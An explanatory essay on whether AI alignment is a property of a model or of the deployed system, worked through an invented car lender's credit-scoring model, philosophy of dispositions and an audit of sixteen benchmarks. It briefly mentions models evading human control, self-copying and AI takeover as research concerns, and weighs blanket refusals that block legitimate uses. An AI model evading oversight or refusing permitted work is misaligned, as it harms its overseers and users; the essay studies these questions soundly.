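# Is alignment a property of a model or of the system it is deployed into?

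## Models, deployed systems and the people they score

Alignment is the match between what an AI does and what people want from it, though researchers differ over whose wishes count and what has to match them. Developers and journalists mostly apply the word to a model, the program that comes out of training. But people usually encounter a model as one component of something larger, such as a bank's loan decision or an assistant on a company's website. Credit scoring is useful for studying the difference between a model and the system it is part of, because lenders have used statistical models for decades and economists have recorded a good deal of what happened to the borrowers.

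### One model, two uses

A hypothetical car lender uses one model to estimate, from an applicant's credit record, the probability of default, meaning failure to repay as agreed. In its first year, the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10% and charges everyone else 8% interest. In its second year, it refuses nobody and sets each person's rate at 6% plus half a percentage point for every percentage point of estimated risk.

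The model is the same in both years, so an applicant whose risk it estimates at 12% in one year would get the same estimate in the other. That applicant gets no loan in the first year but gets one at 12% interest in the second, with higher monthly payments than a safer borrower would have.

The lender also never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A borrower charged 12% does leave a repayment record, but the higher payments may have contributed to any default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified example in which a bank charges a risky applicant a high rate, which makes default even more likely. The example illustrates a mechanism, but how strong the effect is among real borrowers is an empirical question.

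Real lenders have moved from using risk models to accept or reject applicants towards using them to set interest rates. *Risk-based Pricing of Interest Rates in Household Loan Markets* (Edelberg, 2003) reports that in the early 1990s conventional US lenders still posted a single "house rate" for each type of loan and rejected most high-risk applicants. In the mid-1990s they began to vary the rate with the risk. Edelberg estimated from household surveys that the extra interest charged for each one-percentage-point rise in the probability of bankruptcy tripled for first mortgages and doubled for car loans. Very high-risk households gained access to credit, but at such high rates that their total borrowing rose less than other households' or, for some types of loan, fell. The models also improved and data storage became much cheaper over the same years, so these figures do not isolate the effect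 of using the models to set rates.

A current case comes closer to holding the model fixed. Fannie Mae is a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, and its purchasing rules shape the terms on which they lend. For loans that a person assesses, Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) generally sets a minimum credit score of 620 at a fixed rate and 640 at an adjustable rate. Loans that go through its automated program, Desktop Underwriter, had a minimum of 620 until November 2025, when Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed it in favour of the program's own risk analysis.

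The score still affects the price on both routes. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) sets a one-off charge to the lender, who can pass it on to the borrower. For a standard long-term loan to buy a home, covering between 75% and 80% of the home's value, the charge is 0.375% of the loan at a score of 780 or more and 2.75% at 639 or less. On a $300,000 loan, that is $1,125 and $8,250 respectively, before any waivers. A score of 610, calculated with the same formula, can therefore rule out a loan on the manual route but only raise its price on the automated one.

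### How a lender builds a credit score and acts on it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *What is a credit score?*, defines a credit score as a prediction, based on a person's credit reports, of their credit behaviour, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. Companies use the score to decide whether to offer credit and to set the interest rate and credit limit.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) explains how model builders arrive at such a prediction. They take a sample of past borrowers and each one's credit record as it stood on some date. The facts they draw from the record, such as late payments or the share of the credit limit in use, are the *features*. They then look up the *outcome*, which is what each borrower did over the following 18 to 24 months. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) explains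 that US scoring conventionally treats a borrower as a defaulter if they fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within eight quarters. Defaults are fairly rare, and a traditional rule of thumb is that the sample should include at least 1,500 of them.

Fitting the model means finding the weights on the features that best separate the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The usual method is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds of default. The invented lender's model might be:

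log-odds of default = −4 + (number of late payments) + 2 × (share of credit limit in use)

Someone who has one late payment and is using half their limit gets log-odds of −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The numbers −4, 1 and 2 are the model's *parameters*. A real scoring model typically has eight to fifteen features, but the machine-learning model that Albanesi and Vamossy built to compare with a conventional score has 79.

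Before using the model, the builders test it on a hold-out sample, a set of past borrowers whom they left out of the fitting. They also convert its raw output into a score that is easier to read. The most common FICO scores, from the Fair Isaac Corporation, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk.

A score only ranks people. Each lender sets its own rule for turning the ranking into a decision, either a cut-off or steps in the interest rate. Lenders follow the ranking only loosely when they set prices. Abdymomunov, Elul and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Loan Pricing and Credit Risk*, fitted simple default models to 1.25 million US mortgages and about 285,000 credit card accounts. Interest rates rose with predicted default and levelled off slightly at the riskiest end, yet loans with the same predicted risk carried quite different rates. Regional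 default rates accounted for some of the difference.

The effects of a model's errors also depend on the rule applied to its scores. A model is *calibrated* if its estimated risks match actual frequencies, so that about one in ten people given a 10% risk of default do default. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of one online lender, found signs that the lender's internal score was miscalibrated across groups, which gave Black borrowers relatively favourable interest rates compared with White borrowers and gave women slightly unfavourable ones. The audit also estimated that if the lender switched to a model that took race and gender into account, which US law bars in credit scoring, approval rates would fall by more than three percentage points for Black borrowers and rise by about one point for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The same pattern of error therefore affects how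 much some people pay and whether others get a loan.

### The terms, with four borrowers

The table shows the invented lender's model applied to four past borrowers from its hold-out sample. The last two columns give the lender's decision about a new applicant with an identical record.

| Past borrower | Late payments | Credit limit in use | Estimated risk | Outcome | Loss | New applicant, cut-off rule | New applicant, price rule |
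|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 10% | 2% | repaid | 0.0004 | loan at 8% | loan at 7% |
| Ben | 0 | 50% | 5% | repaid | 0.0025 | loan at 8% | loan at 8.5% |
| Carla | 1 | 50% | 12% | repaid | 0.0144 | refusal | loan at 12% |
| Dev | 1 | 100% | 27% | defaulted | 0.5329 | refusal | loan at 19.5% |

The *model* is the trained program alone, consisting of its learned parameters and the outputs they give for each input. Here these are three numbers and the column of estimated risks. The *deployed system* is the model together with its prompts, tools, decision rules, operators and users. A lender's model has no prompts, but the lender has a rule for acting on the estimates and staff who apply it.

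*Loss* is the penalty for one prediction. The table uses squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the estimate. The estimate for Dev was 0.27 and Dev defaulted, so the loss is 0.73², or 0.5329. The average loss over the four borrowers is 0.1376. It is the same whether the lender uses the cut-off or the price rule, because the calculation uses neither rule.

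Four people are too few to judge a model by. What matters is the average loss over a whole population, and that depends on who is in it. A *distribution* is how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs in a population, and *risk*, in the statistical sense, is the average loss over a distribution. (Lenders also say "risk" for one person's chance of default, which is the sense of "estimated risk" in the table.) Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, write it as

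Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) when z comes from D

where θ stands for the parameters, D for the distribution, z for one person's features and outcome, and ℓ for the loss.

Risk can change through either of the formula's two inputs. Suppose a town has 40% Anas, 30% Bens, 20% Carlas and 10% Devs, and people of each type default exactly as often as the model estimates. The model's risk there is about 0.063. In a second town with 10% Anas, 20% Bens, 30% Carlas and 40% Devs, the risk is about 0.122. The model has the same parameters in both towns and its estimates are exactly right in both, but its risk is higher in the second because more people there have outcomes that are hard to predict.

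A distribution can also shift while everyone's features stay the same. If people with Dev's record begin to default 40% of the time instead of 27%, perhaps because jobs have become scarce, the average loss on them rises from about 0.197 to 0.257, and the estimate is now wrong as well. Something like this happened to a widely used credit score. Albanesi and Vamossy measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It did so about 85% of the time on average, but notably less often during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

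The usual remedy is *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on the newest data, gathered while the last version was in use. The Federal Reserve reported that credit-score developers typically do this every couple of years, and more often in volatile times. The invented lender's newest data would depend on its rule. A year of the cut-off would produce repayment records for Anas and Bens only, while a year of risk-based prices would produce records for all four types, each at a different interest rate. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions cannot affect the data distribution. Performative prediction, the branch of theory that Perdomo and colleagues founded, drops that assumption.

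### The same division in a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind AI chat assistants, also consists of parameters, usually billions of them. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful or careful, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model on these judgements to give higher scores to the sort of answer people preferred, then adjust the language model's parameters until its answers score highly. Many developers also use written principles and judgements from other AI models. When a company calls a language model aligned, it often means that the model has had this sort of training.

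To turn a model's parameters into a product, a developer builds a *scaffold* around the model, consisting of prompts, memory, tools and an interface. One company might instruct a model to tutor schoolchildren in algebra and give it no tools. Another might connect the same model to an employee's email account, with permission to send and delete messages. A mistake in the tutor's output can confuse a pupil, but a comparable mistake in the email product can delete a year of correspondence before anyone sees the error.

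A scaffold acts on a model's output much as the lender's cut-off does, by determining which outputs lead to actions. It also changes the model's input, which the cut-off does not, by adding instructions, stored notes and results from tools. The same parameters can therefore produce quite different text in two products, as well as have different effects.

### The question and the order of judging it

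Suppose that the invented lender, or the maker of the email assistant, announces that its model is aligned. Can a test of the model before use settle whether that is so, or must someone observe its effects once it is in use? Judging the announcement takes several steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Decide what the word describes (the model, the deployed system or a relation between them) and what the *alignment target* is, meaning the intentions, rules, values or outcomes against which someone calls it aligned.
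2. Test the model alone, and establish how far the results reach.
3. Trace how decisions based on the model change borrowers and the records about them.
4. Score the model on the population that its own use produces.
5. Measure what a real deployment changed, compared with what would have happened without it.
6. Judge the effect on borrowers as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from credit. AI assistants and groups of AI agents need the same checks, applied to conversations and actions instead of loans. The answers also affect how gradually a developer should release a system, what it should monitor afterwards, and who is responsible when the model passed its tests but the deployment still did harm.

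## Deciding what the word aligned describes

"Aligned" is an incomplete description unless it specifies what is aligned and with what. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between a thing, x, and the standard it has to match, y. It sorts the uses of the word in machine-learning research into three ideals, each with its own x and y.

| Ideal | What has to match (x) | What it has to match (y) | An AI falls short if |
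|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | behaviour that developers can measure locally | the developers' intentions | its outputs are worse than the most competent ones possible |
| Social Judiciousness | AI deployed in realistic settings | some external moral or social standard | its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society |
| Takeover Avoidance | the optimization target of very capable future systems | targets that do not lead to a takeover | it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world |

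An optimization target is the state of affairs that a system steers towards, which may differ from the one its developers specified.

Progress on one ideal can be a setback for another. A recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers wanted, succeeds at Task Reliability but fails at Social Judiciousness if it leaves its users addicted or more polarized. Training a language model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which may worry researchers who fear an AI takeover. Jha and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without separating these ideals. An official who orders an alignment audit therefore has no clear basis for choosing between, for example, testing for demographic bias and testing whether the AI can copy itself.

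Researchers often leave out y, the alignment target. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper's alignment target from its title and abstract, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". Some of those papers may name a target in the main text, but when the reviewers read a selection closely, they found that many did not specify whose values or norms were meant.

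Each row of the table changes both x and y, so it is hard to tell which one causes a disagreement. Varying them one at a time makes it easier to judge the lender's announcement that its model is aligned.

### A case to try the views on

Suppose the invented lender is in its second year and sets interest rates by risk. It wants accurate estimates of default and a profit. One hundred people with Dev's record take a car loan at 19.5%. The model estimated their risk of default at 27%, and 27 of them default.

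A borrower who repays ends up $1,500 better off than without the loan, because the car made a better job possible. A borrower who defaults ends up $6,000 worse off, having lost the car, the payments already made and a usable credit record. As a group, the borrowers lose 27 × $6,000 − 73 × $1,500, or $52,500. The lender makes $3,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, so it earns 73 × $3,000 − 27 × $4,000, or $111,000. The model has done what the lender intended, and the borrowers are worse off by an average of $525 each.

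### Alignment as what an AI is trying to do

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano has in mind something like a human assistant who may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, but is still trying to help H. If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, it is mistaken but still aligned. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment*.

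This definition best supports the view that alignment belongs to the model. If an AI has motives, they are part of it and go with it from one job to the next, whereas the harm it does also depends on luck and other people's actions. The definition also separates two kinds of failure that need different remedies. A well-meaning assistant should make fewer mistakes as it learns more, but a badly motivated one becomes more dangerous. Christiano thinks a broader definition would also be defensible, but that it would include many problems that are less urgent and need quite different techniques.

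However, Christiano ascribes the motive to "an AI", which is not quite the same as a set of parameters. A language model prompted to win a negotiation at any cost pursues a different goal from the same model prompted to mediate. A motive belongs to the model only to the extent that it persists across prompts.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" for two reasons. First, it is unclear what would count as an AI's motive. It can't be the objective that training optimized, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not generally aim at it. Second, "what H wants" is even harder to define. Critics illustrate this imprecision with a program that infers a person's wishes from their behaviour, using a false assumption about how people choose. The program will work hard to satisfy wishes that the person does not have. Whether it is trying to help and failing,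 or pursuing something else, seems to depend on how an observer chooses to describe it. Others object that the definition excludes important problems from alignment, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, and so makes them look less pressing.

The lender's model is an awkward fit, because a formula with three parameters is not trying to do anything. Christiano acknowledges that the term "alignment" becomes hard to apply at very low levels of capability. Under the model view, only Task Reliability still applies to a credit score, and the lender's model is aligned by that standard because its estimates are as accurate as the lender wanted.

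A much more capable AI that ran the whole lending business would also count as intent-aligned if it sincerely pursued the lender's profit at the borrowers' expense, because the lender is H and the AI would be trying to do what H wants. Unlike in the apples example, the harm would not come from a misunderstanding. The definition sets no condition on how the AI treats people other than H. That is a serious gap for anyone who takes "aligned" to mean that the borrowers will be treated well, although Christiano was trying to name a narrower problem and did not intend the word to guarantee good conduct.

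### Judging by results, and the trouble with hindsight

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that outcomes alone cannot establish whether a system is misaligned. If borrowers lose money, that does not by itself show that the lender's AI is misaligned, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" can mean an instruction, a broader goal or a result that the user would have endorsed. If nobody specifies the intention beforehand, people can call almost any harm unintended afterwards. "Misaligned" then means only that something went wrong, and no test could have detected misalignment in advance.

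Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that year, the invention might well have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a purely retrospective test would then classify their inventor as misaligned, however many years had passed.

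The verdict on the lender also depends on when outcomes are measured. Six months after the loans, few of the hundred borrowers have defaulted and most are better off with a car. After two years, the group has lost $52,500. After ten years, the balance might be positive again if those who repaid used their improved credit records to get cheap mortgages. A verdict based on outcomes could therefore change twice even though the model and the lender did nothing different.

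This is a reason not to choose the standard after the event, but standards can still concern outcomes. Before making any loans, the lender could have set a target that, two years later, borrowers with Dev's record should be no worse off on average than similar people without the loan. That target specifies a group, a period and a comparison, and the lender would have missed it by $525 per borrower. The claim is testable, though the comparison may be difficult. Großmann doubts that anyone can foresee consequences well enough to align an AI with them in open-ended settings. Großmann also argues, separately, that well-behaved agents can form badly behaved groups and that AI can change the values people use to judge it.

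### Alignment as a property of the deployed system

Since 2023, some alignment researchers have complained that the phrase "aligned model" is usually a type error. In programming, a type error is an operation applied to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. A single run of a language model produces only a fragment of text. Even a paragraph takes repeated runs, and an agent also needs a scaffold that runs the model in a loop so it can act on its own results. These researchers argue that only agents and systems can be aligned, because only they do anything in the world. They say "usually" because a future model could be so capable that even a single output might be dangerous.

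This argument is weak as a point about grammar, because people call a drug safe without thinking that it acts before anyone takes it. It is stronger as a warning about hidden assumptions. Someone who calls a model aligned may be assuming that every system built from it will be aligned too, or that people will build only simple systems from it, and either assumption can be false.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness reached a similar position earlier. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and not of the technical tools inside them. Computer scientists habitually describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, which works well for sorting a list. The paper calls treating fairness the same way an "abstraction error".

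Their main example is the risk score that many US courts give to judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The score's makers might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the gap in treatment between racial groups will stay below some percentage. But judges follow the recommendations inconsistently. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and a judge overrides one in ten of those recommendations for one group and three in ten for the other. The release rates become 54% and 42%, a gap of 12 percentage points that was absent from the tool's recommendations. Proponents of the model view have no good answer to this, because the release decision is what matters to a defendant and the model does not make it.

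Selbst and colleagues list loan default among the prediction problems that have the same mathematical form as predicting reoffending, so programmers readily reuse techniques from one for the other. They also warn that techniques for adapting a model to a new setting represent the change only as a shift in the distribution of features and outcomes, which they think leaves out too much of the change in social context. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) adds workflow, accountability and ways of repairing mistakes to the list of what is missing.

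Unlike the model view, the system view can explain why the lender lost $52,500. Under the cut-off rule from its first year, the lender would have refused everyone with Dev's record and avoided the loss. The model's parameters are the same under both rules, so the loss cannot be a property of the parameters. But enlarging x from the model to the deployed system does not by itself show misalignment, because that system also did what the lender wanted.

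| What is being judged (x) | By the lender's aims (y) | By the borrowers' finances (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | aligned: the estimates are accurate | no answer until someone specifies how a lender uses the estimates |
| System with the cut-off rule | falls short: it forgoes a profit of $111,000 | no loss, though the 73 who would have repaid miss a gain |
| System with the price rule | aligned: it earns $111,000 | misaligned: the group loses $52,500 |

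Whether the price rule counts as aligned depends on the choice of y. We have to look at the whole system to see the borrowers' loss, but a lender can see that loss and still call the system aligned.

### Safety is a separate question

Much of the published argument about models and systems concerns safety, and its conclusions do not automatically apply to alignment. Safety is about whether harm occurs, whatever the cause. An AI locked in a secure box might be safe without being aligned, which is why Christiano excludes such precautions from alignment. An aligned assistant can also be unsafe if it is careless with a gas tap.

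Even "safety" has two established uses, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls "downstream" and "upstream". Downstream safety is the traditional engineering kind, which assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Upstream safety work looks at the most advanced AI models and mostly considers dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

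Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the downstream view to language models. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningless without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and link to a page with the details. The malicious content is on that page, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write harmless ones too, including marketing. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses.

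The argument is persuasive when someone asks a model for one email. It is weaker when someone asks an agent to run the whole campaign, because the agent would also handle the fake page, although a criminal could split the work into innocent-looking requests. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They make an exception for material that is wrong in any context, such as sexual images of children, and say that aligning models to refuse it is important. "Aligning" here means training a model to refuse. They treat alignment as something developers do to a model, and deny only that it is enough to make the model's use safe, so their essay cannot settle whether alignment is a property of the model.

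Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that safety measures sometimes make sense on the model itself and sometimes on the system or its surroundings, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. O'Keefe uses "model property" in a different sense from Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask whether facts about the model alone can settle whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe asks where a developer can usefully intervene, so both can be right about the same case.

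Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in a correction to their essay. They had first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They now agree that the harm depends on context, but still consider it a worthwhile trade-off for developers to make models refuse all nude images, which is O'Keefe's point. They and O'Keefe still differ on how often a blanket refusal blocks few enough legitimate uses to be worthwhile. Refusing all nude images blocks few, while refusing to write emails would block far too many.

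The lender could also change the model to reduce a harm that the model alone does not cause. If it capped every estimate at 20%, its pricing rule would charge people with Dev's record 16% instead of 19.5%. The cap would help them by making the model less accurate, and therefore less aligned by the lender's original standard.

### Alignment as a relation, like solubility

Table salt dissolves readily in water but hardly at all in cooking oil, so "salt is soluble" is short for a statement that names a solvent and, for precision, a temperature. On the relational view, "this model is aligned" is likewise short for "model M is aligned with target T in setting S", which means that if people used M in S, the result would tend to satisfy T. The setting is everything in the deployed system apart from the model. Like solubility, alignment in this sense comes in degrees.

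Philosophers call such properties *dispositions*, tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Something can have a disposition that never shows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if someone struck it. A model may likewise have a disposition to reveal private data under a prompt that nobody has yet tried. The relational view therefore differs from judging a model by its results, since a clean record in one setting does not prove that the disposition is absent.

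Dispositions also usually have a causal basis, such as the microscopic structure that makes glass break easily. A model's parameters are part of the causal basis for whatever it does, which partly supports the view that alignment is a property of the model. Developers can change what a model would do across many settings by changing its parameters, as glassmakers can toughen glass.

Whether something dissolves also depends on the solvent. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes dispositions that come in pairs, where two things respond to each other and jointly produce a result. A default on an expensive loan fits that description, since it takes both a high price and a borrower who cannot afford it.

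Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can depend on an object's surroundings. If someone changes the lock on a door, for example, it is debatable whether the old key has lost a property. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, holds that all dispositions belong to the object itself, which has them because of how it would interact with other things. On Park's account, the lender's model had the same dispositions in both years, to be harmless with one rule and harmful with the other. An opponent would say that the model lost a disposition when the lender changed the rule. Both would predict the same losses for the same borrowers, so an auditor who names the rule in the audit does not need to settle the dispute.

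An auditor needs to know how much of the surroundings to include, and this is a weak point of the system view. An auditor could count the car dealer, the credit bureau or the whole economy as part of the lender's system. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), a philosophical paper about where intelligence resides, offers a usable limit. A disposition belongs to a system if the whole has it and no smaller part does. For example, each component of a circuit that lights a bulb has its own tendencies, but only the whole circuit has the tendency to light bulbs.

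By that test, the tendency to estimate a 27% risk from Dev's record belongs to the model, because the model gives that estimate no matter what anyone does with it. The tendency to charge people like Dev 19.5% belongs to the model and the pricing rule together. The tendency to leave them $525 worse off also depends on the borrowers and their budgets. So the right x depends on y, because testing the model can show whether it meets a target about estimates but not whether a target about borrowers' finances is met.

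*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure for autonomous robots. Developers first reduce the failures caused by the robot itself to an acceptable level and document their work. Experts on the place where the robot will work then use that documentation to list what could go wrong there, including problems that only organizational or social measures can solve. For example, people might misunderstand the robot's role, or the place might be far more complex than the test site.

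The relational view raises two serious worries. It may be too permissive, since almost any model is aligned with some target in some setting. For example, a model that refuses every request is perfectly aligned with the target of never giving bad advice. Großmann's demand that people fix the target in advance helps, but they can still fix a trivial one. The view may also require more detail about the setting than some companies can give. A lender can describe its setting in a page, but a company that sells access to a general-purpose language model cannot list the settings in which its customers will use it, and can at best name the kinds of setting it has tested.

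In the lender's case, the relational view replaces one statement with several. The model is aligned with the aim of accurate estimates under either rule. Under the price rule, it is also aligned with the lender's aim of profit but misaligned with the aim of leaving borrowers no worse off. The announcement was therefore incomplete, and a borrower and an investor could each complete it with a different aim and both be right. This doesn't settle which aim the lender ought to have.

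### What would count as evidence

Part of this disagreement is about words, and no experiment will settle that part. Christiano thought the problem of an AI's motives needed a name, though he had no strong view on whether that name should be "alignment". But each view also leads its holders to expect certain test results.

If alignment belongs to the model, results from testing it alone should carry over to the products that use it. Evidence would support this view if models that did well alone also did well with many different prompts, tools and decision rules, and if switching models changed behaviour more than switching products did. Evidence would count against it if the same parameters met a fixed target in one product and missed it in another. A defender could answer that the model has a single complex disposition that produces different behaviour in different settings. Testers would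 then have to test the model in those settings, and the defender's view would differ little from the relational view.

If "aligned" describes a model's motives, showing that a model is aligned takes more than a behavioural test, because the test does not show why the model behaved as it did. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that two systems can behave identically throughout an evaluation and still have different dispositions. Finding a pattern inside a model that researchers have labelled "honesty" is also not enough, unless they show that the pattern causes honest behaviour, including in unfamiliar situations. As one test, the paper suggests perturbing a model and then removing the perturbation, which can distinguish a stable disposition from a response that something is steering at that moment.

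Cases where changing only a model's surroundings changes the result, as the change of pricing rule did, support the system view. Failures that recur in every product using the model count against that view. If a model produced sexual images of children on request whatever its scaffold, it would be natural to blame the model, and describing the rest of each system would add nothing to the explanation.

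The relational view predicts that a verdict will hold steady while the setting and the target stay fixed, and may change when either changes. If the setting made no difference, there would be no need to mention it. A harder problem arises if the verdict drifts while the lender keeps the same model, rule and target. This could happen because the lender's next applicants may include people whom its last prices pushed into default, whereas dissolving salt in a glass of tap water today does not change the water that comes from the tap tomorrow.

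## What tests of the model alone can establish

The invented lender's hold-out test measured only how accurate the model's estimates are for people like the borrowers in the sample. Developers of language models use a similar tool, the *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that benchmark scores alone cannot support claims about deployed systems.

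### The argument from identical parameters

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's parameters (also called weights), S is the scaffold, and C is the context, meaning the users, the kind of task and the arrangements for oversight. In the lender's case, M is the formula with three numbers, the pricing rule plays the part of S, and the borrowers belong to C.

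Their example is medical. Suppose two clinics use the same language model to answer questions about medicines. One clinic passes each question straight to the model and shows the doctor its first reply. The other adds a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. A doctor at each clinic asks about a drug interaction. The doctor at the first clinic gets an answer, while the doctor at the second gets a request for the missing details. The argument then has four steps:

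1. Both clinics have the same M.
2. The behaviour B differs between them.
3. A test whose result depends only on M gives the same result for both clinics.
4. So nobody can work out from that result which behaviour a clinic will get.

Statisticians would say that M does not *identify* B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference, and in real products neither is usually true.

The argument is valid, and one real pair of deployments like this refutes the claim that a test of the model settles everything. But the argument doesn't show how much M narrows down the possible behaviour, and some useful claims about models still hold.

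A tester can, for example, list some scaffolds and contexts and claim that the model meets a given target in all of them. Once the list is fixed, the truth of the claim depends only on M, so "aligned across these scaffolds" describes the model, even though checking it requires running the scaffolds. Every test of a language model uses some scaffold, because the model needs an input. Even a bare question with no instructions is one value of S, and few commercial products use the model that way.

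Other surviving claims describe limits on what a model can do. The lender's formula starts at log-odds of −4, and neither late payments nor credit use can be negative, so the model never estimates a risk below 1.8%. Under the price rule, no borrower can get a rate below 6.9%. The lender can prove the 1.8% minimum from the model's parameters alone.

Nobody can work out such limits from the billions of parameters in a language model, and ordinary testing can only set a minimum for the model's worst rate of harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers 4% of the time under some prompt, its worst rate over all prompts is at least 4%. If 100 answers to a question under one prompt include no harmful ones, the true rate for that question and prompt is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce no harmful answers in 100 less than one time in twenty. The rate under another prompt could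 still be anything.

### What published benchmarks score

Benchmarks could still be good evidence about deployed systems if they covered the behaviour that scaffolds and users affect. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven benchmarks to check whether they do, and later added five more in case the selection had skewed the result.

Two trained coders from outside the team read each benchmark's paper and documentation. They scored it on eight dimensions:

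- asking for clarification
- letting the user steer how the model reaches an answer
- helping the user check the answer
- remembering earlier parts of a conversation
- building a shared understanding
- sharing out the work of correcting mistakes
- adapting to a particular user
- fitting a realistic workflow with rules and oversight

The coders gave a benchmark 0 if it did not measure the dimension, 1 if it did partly or incidentally, and 2 if it did explicitly. They had to support every score above 0 with a quotation.

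They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest on clarification, at 0.58 in the main audit, because it was hard to tell whether a benchmark measured clarification or merely involved it.

All sixteen benchmarks scored 0 on helping the user check an answer. Only τ-bench scored above 0 on letting the user steer the process, and it received a 1. It tests agents that use tools and follow a set of policies while talking to a user. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logs of real conversations, but it scores only a single final response against a checklist, so most of the interaction between the user and the model is not scored.

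The finding about checking depends partly on a strict definition. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, a 1 because it includes measures of how well models explain themselves. The other gave it a 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than product users. The coders' rule for borderline cases favoured the lower score. If help for researchers counted, one benchmark in sixteen would touch on the subject, and the finding would barely change.

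The coders scored what benchmarks measure, not how models perform. A model might be excellent at helping doctors check its advice, but high marks on all sixteen benchmarks would be no evidence of that.

### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether the unmeasured behaviour changes with the scaffold. They wrote four system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve questions left out something important, and the other three were complete and served as controls. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced them. Where they disagreed, the lower score counted.

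The table shows the average score for helping the user check the answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each figure comes from the 12 incomplete questions.

| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

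The last prompt raised Claude's score by 1.58 points, and Claude got the highest possible mark on all twelve questions. The prompt didn't change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored lower with it than with the plain prompt, but Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance.

So the effect of a scaffold depends on the model inside it. A company with a prompt that works well with one model would have to test it again after switching to another. Neither the model nor the scaffold clearly matters more. Changing the prompt moved Claude's score by up to 1.67 points, and changing the model under the last prompt moved the score by the same amount.

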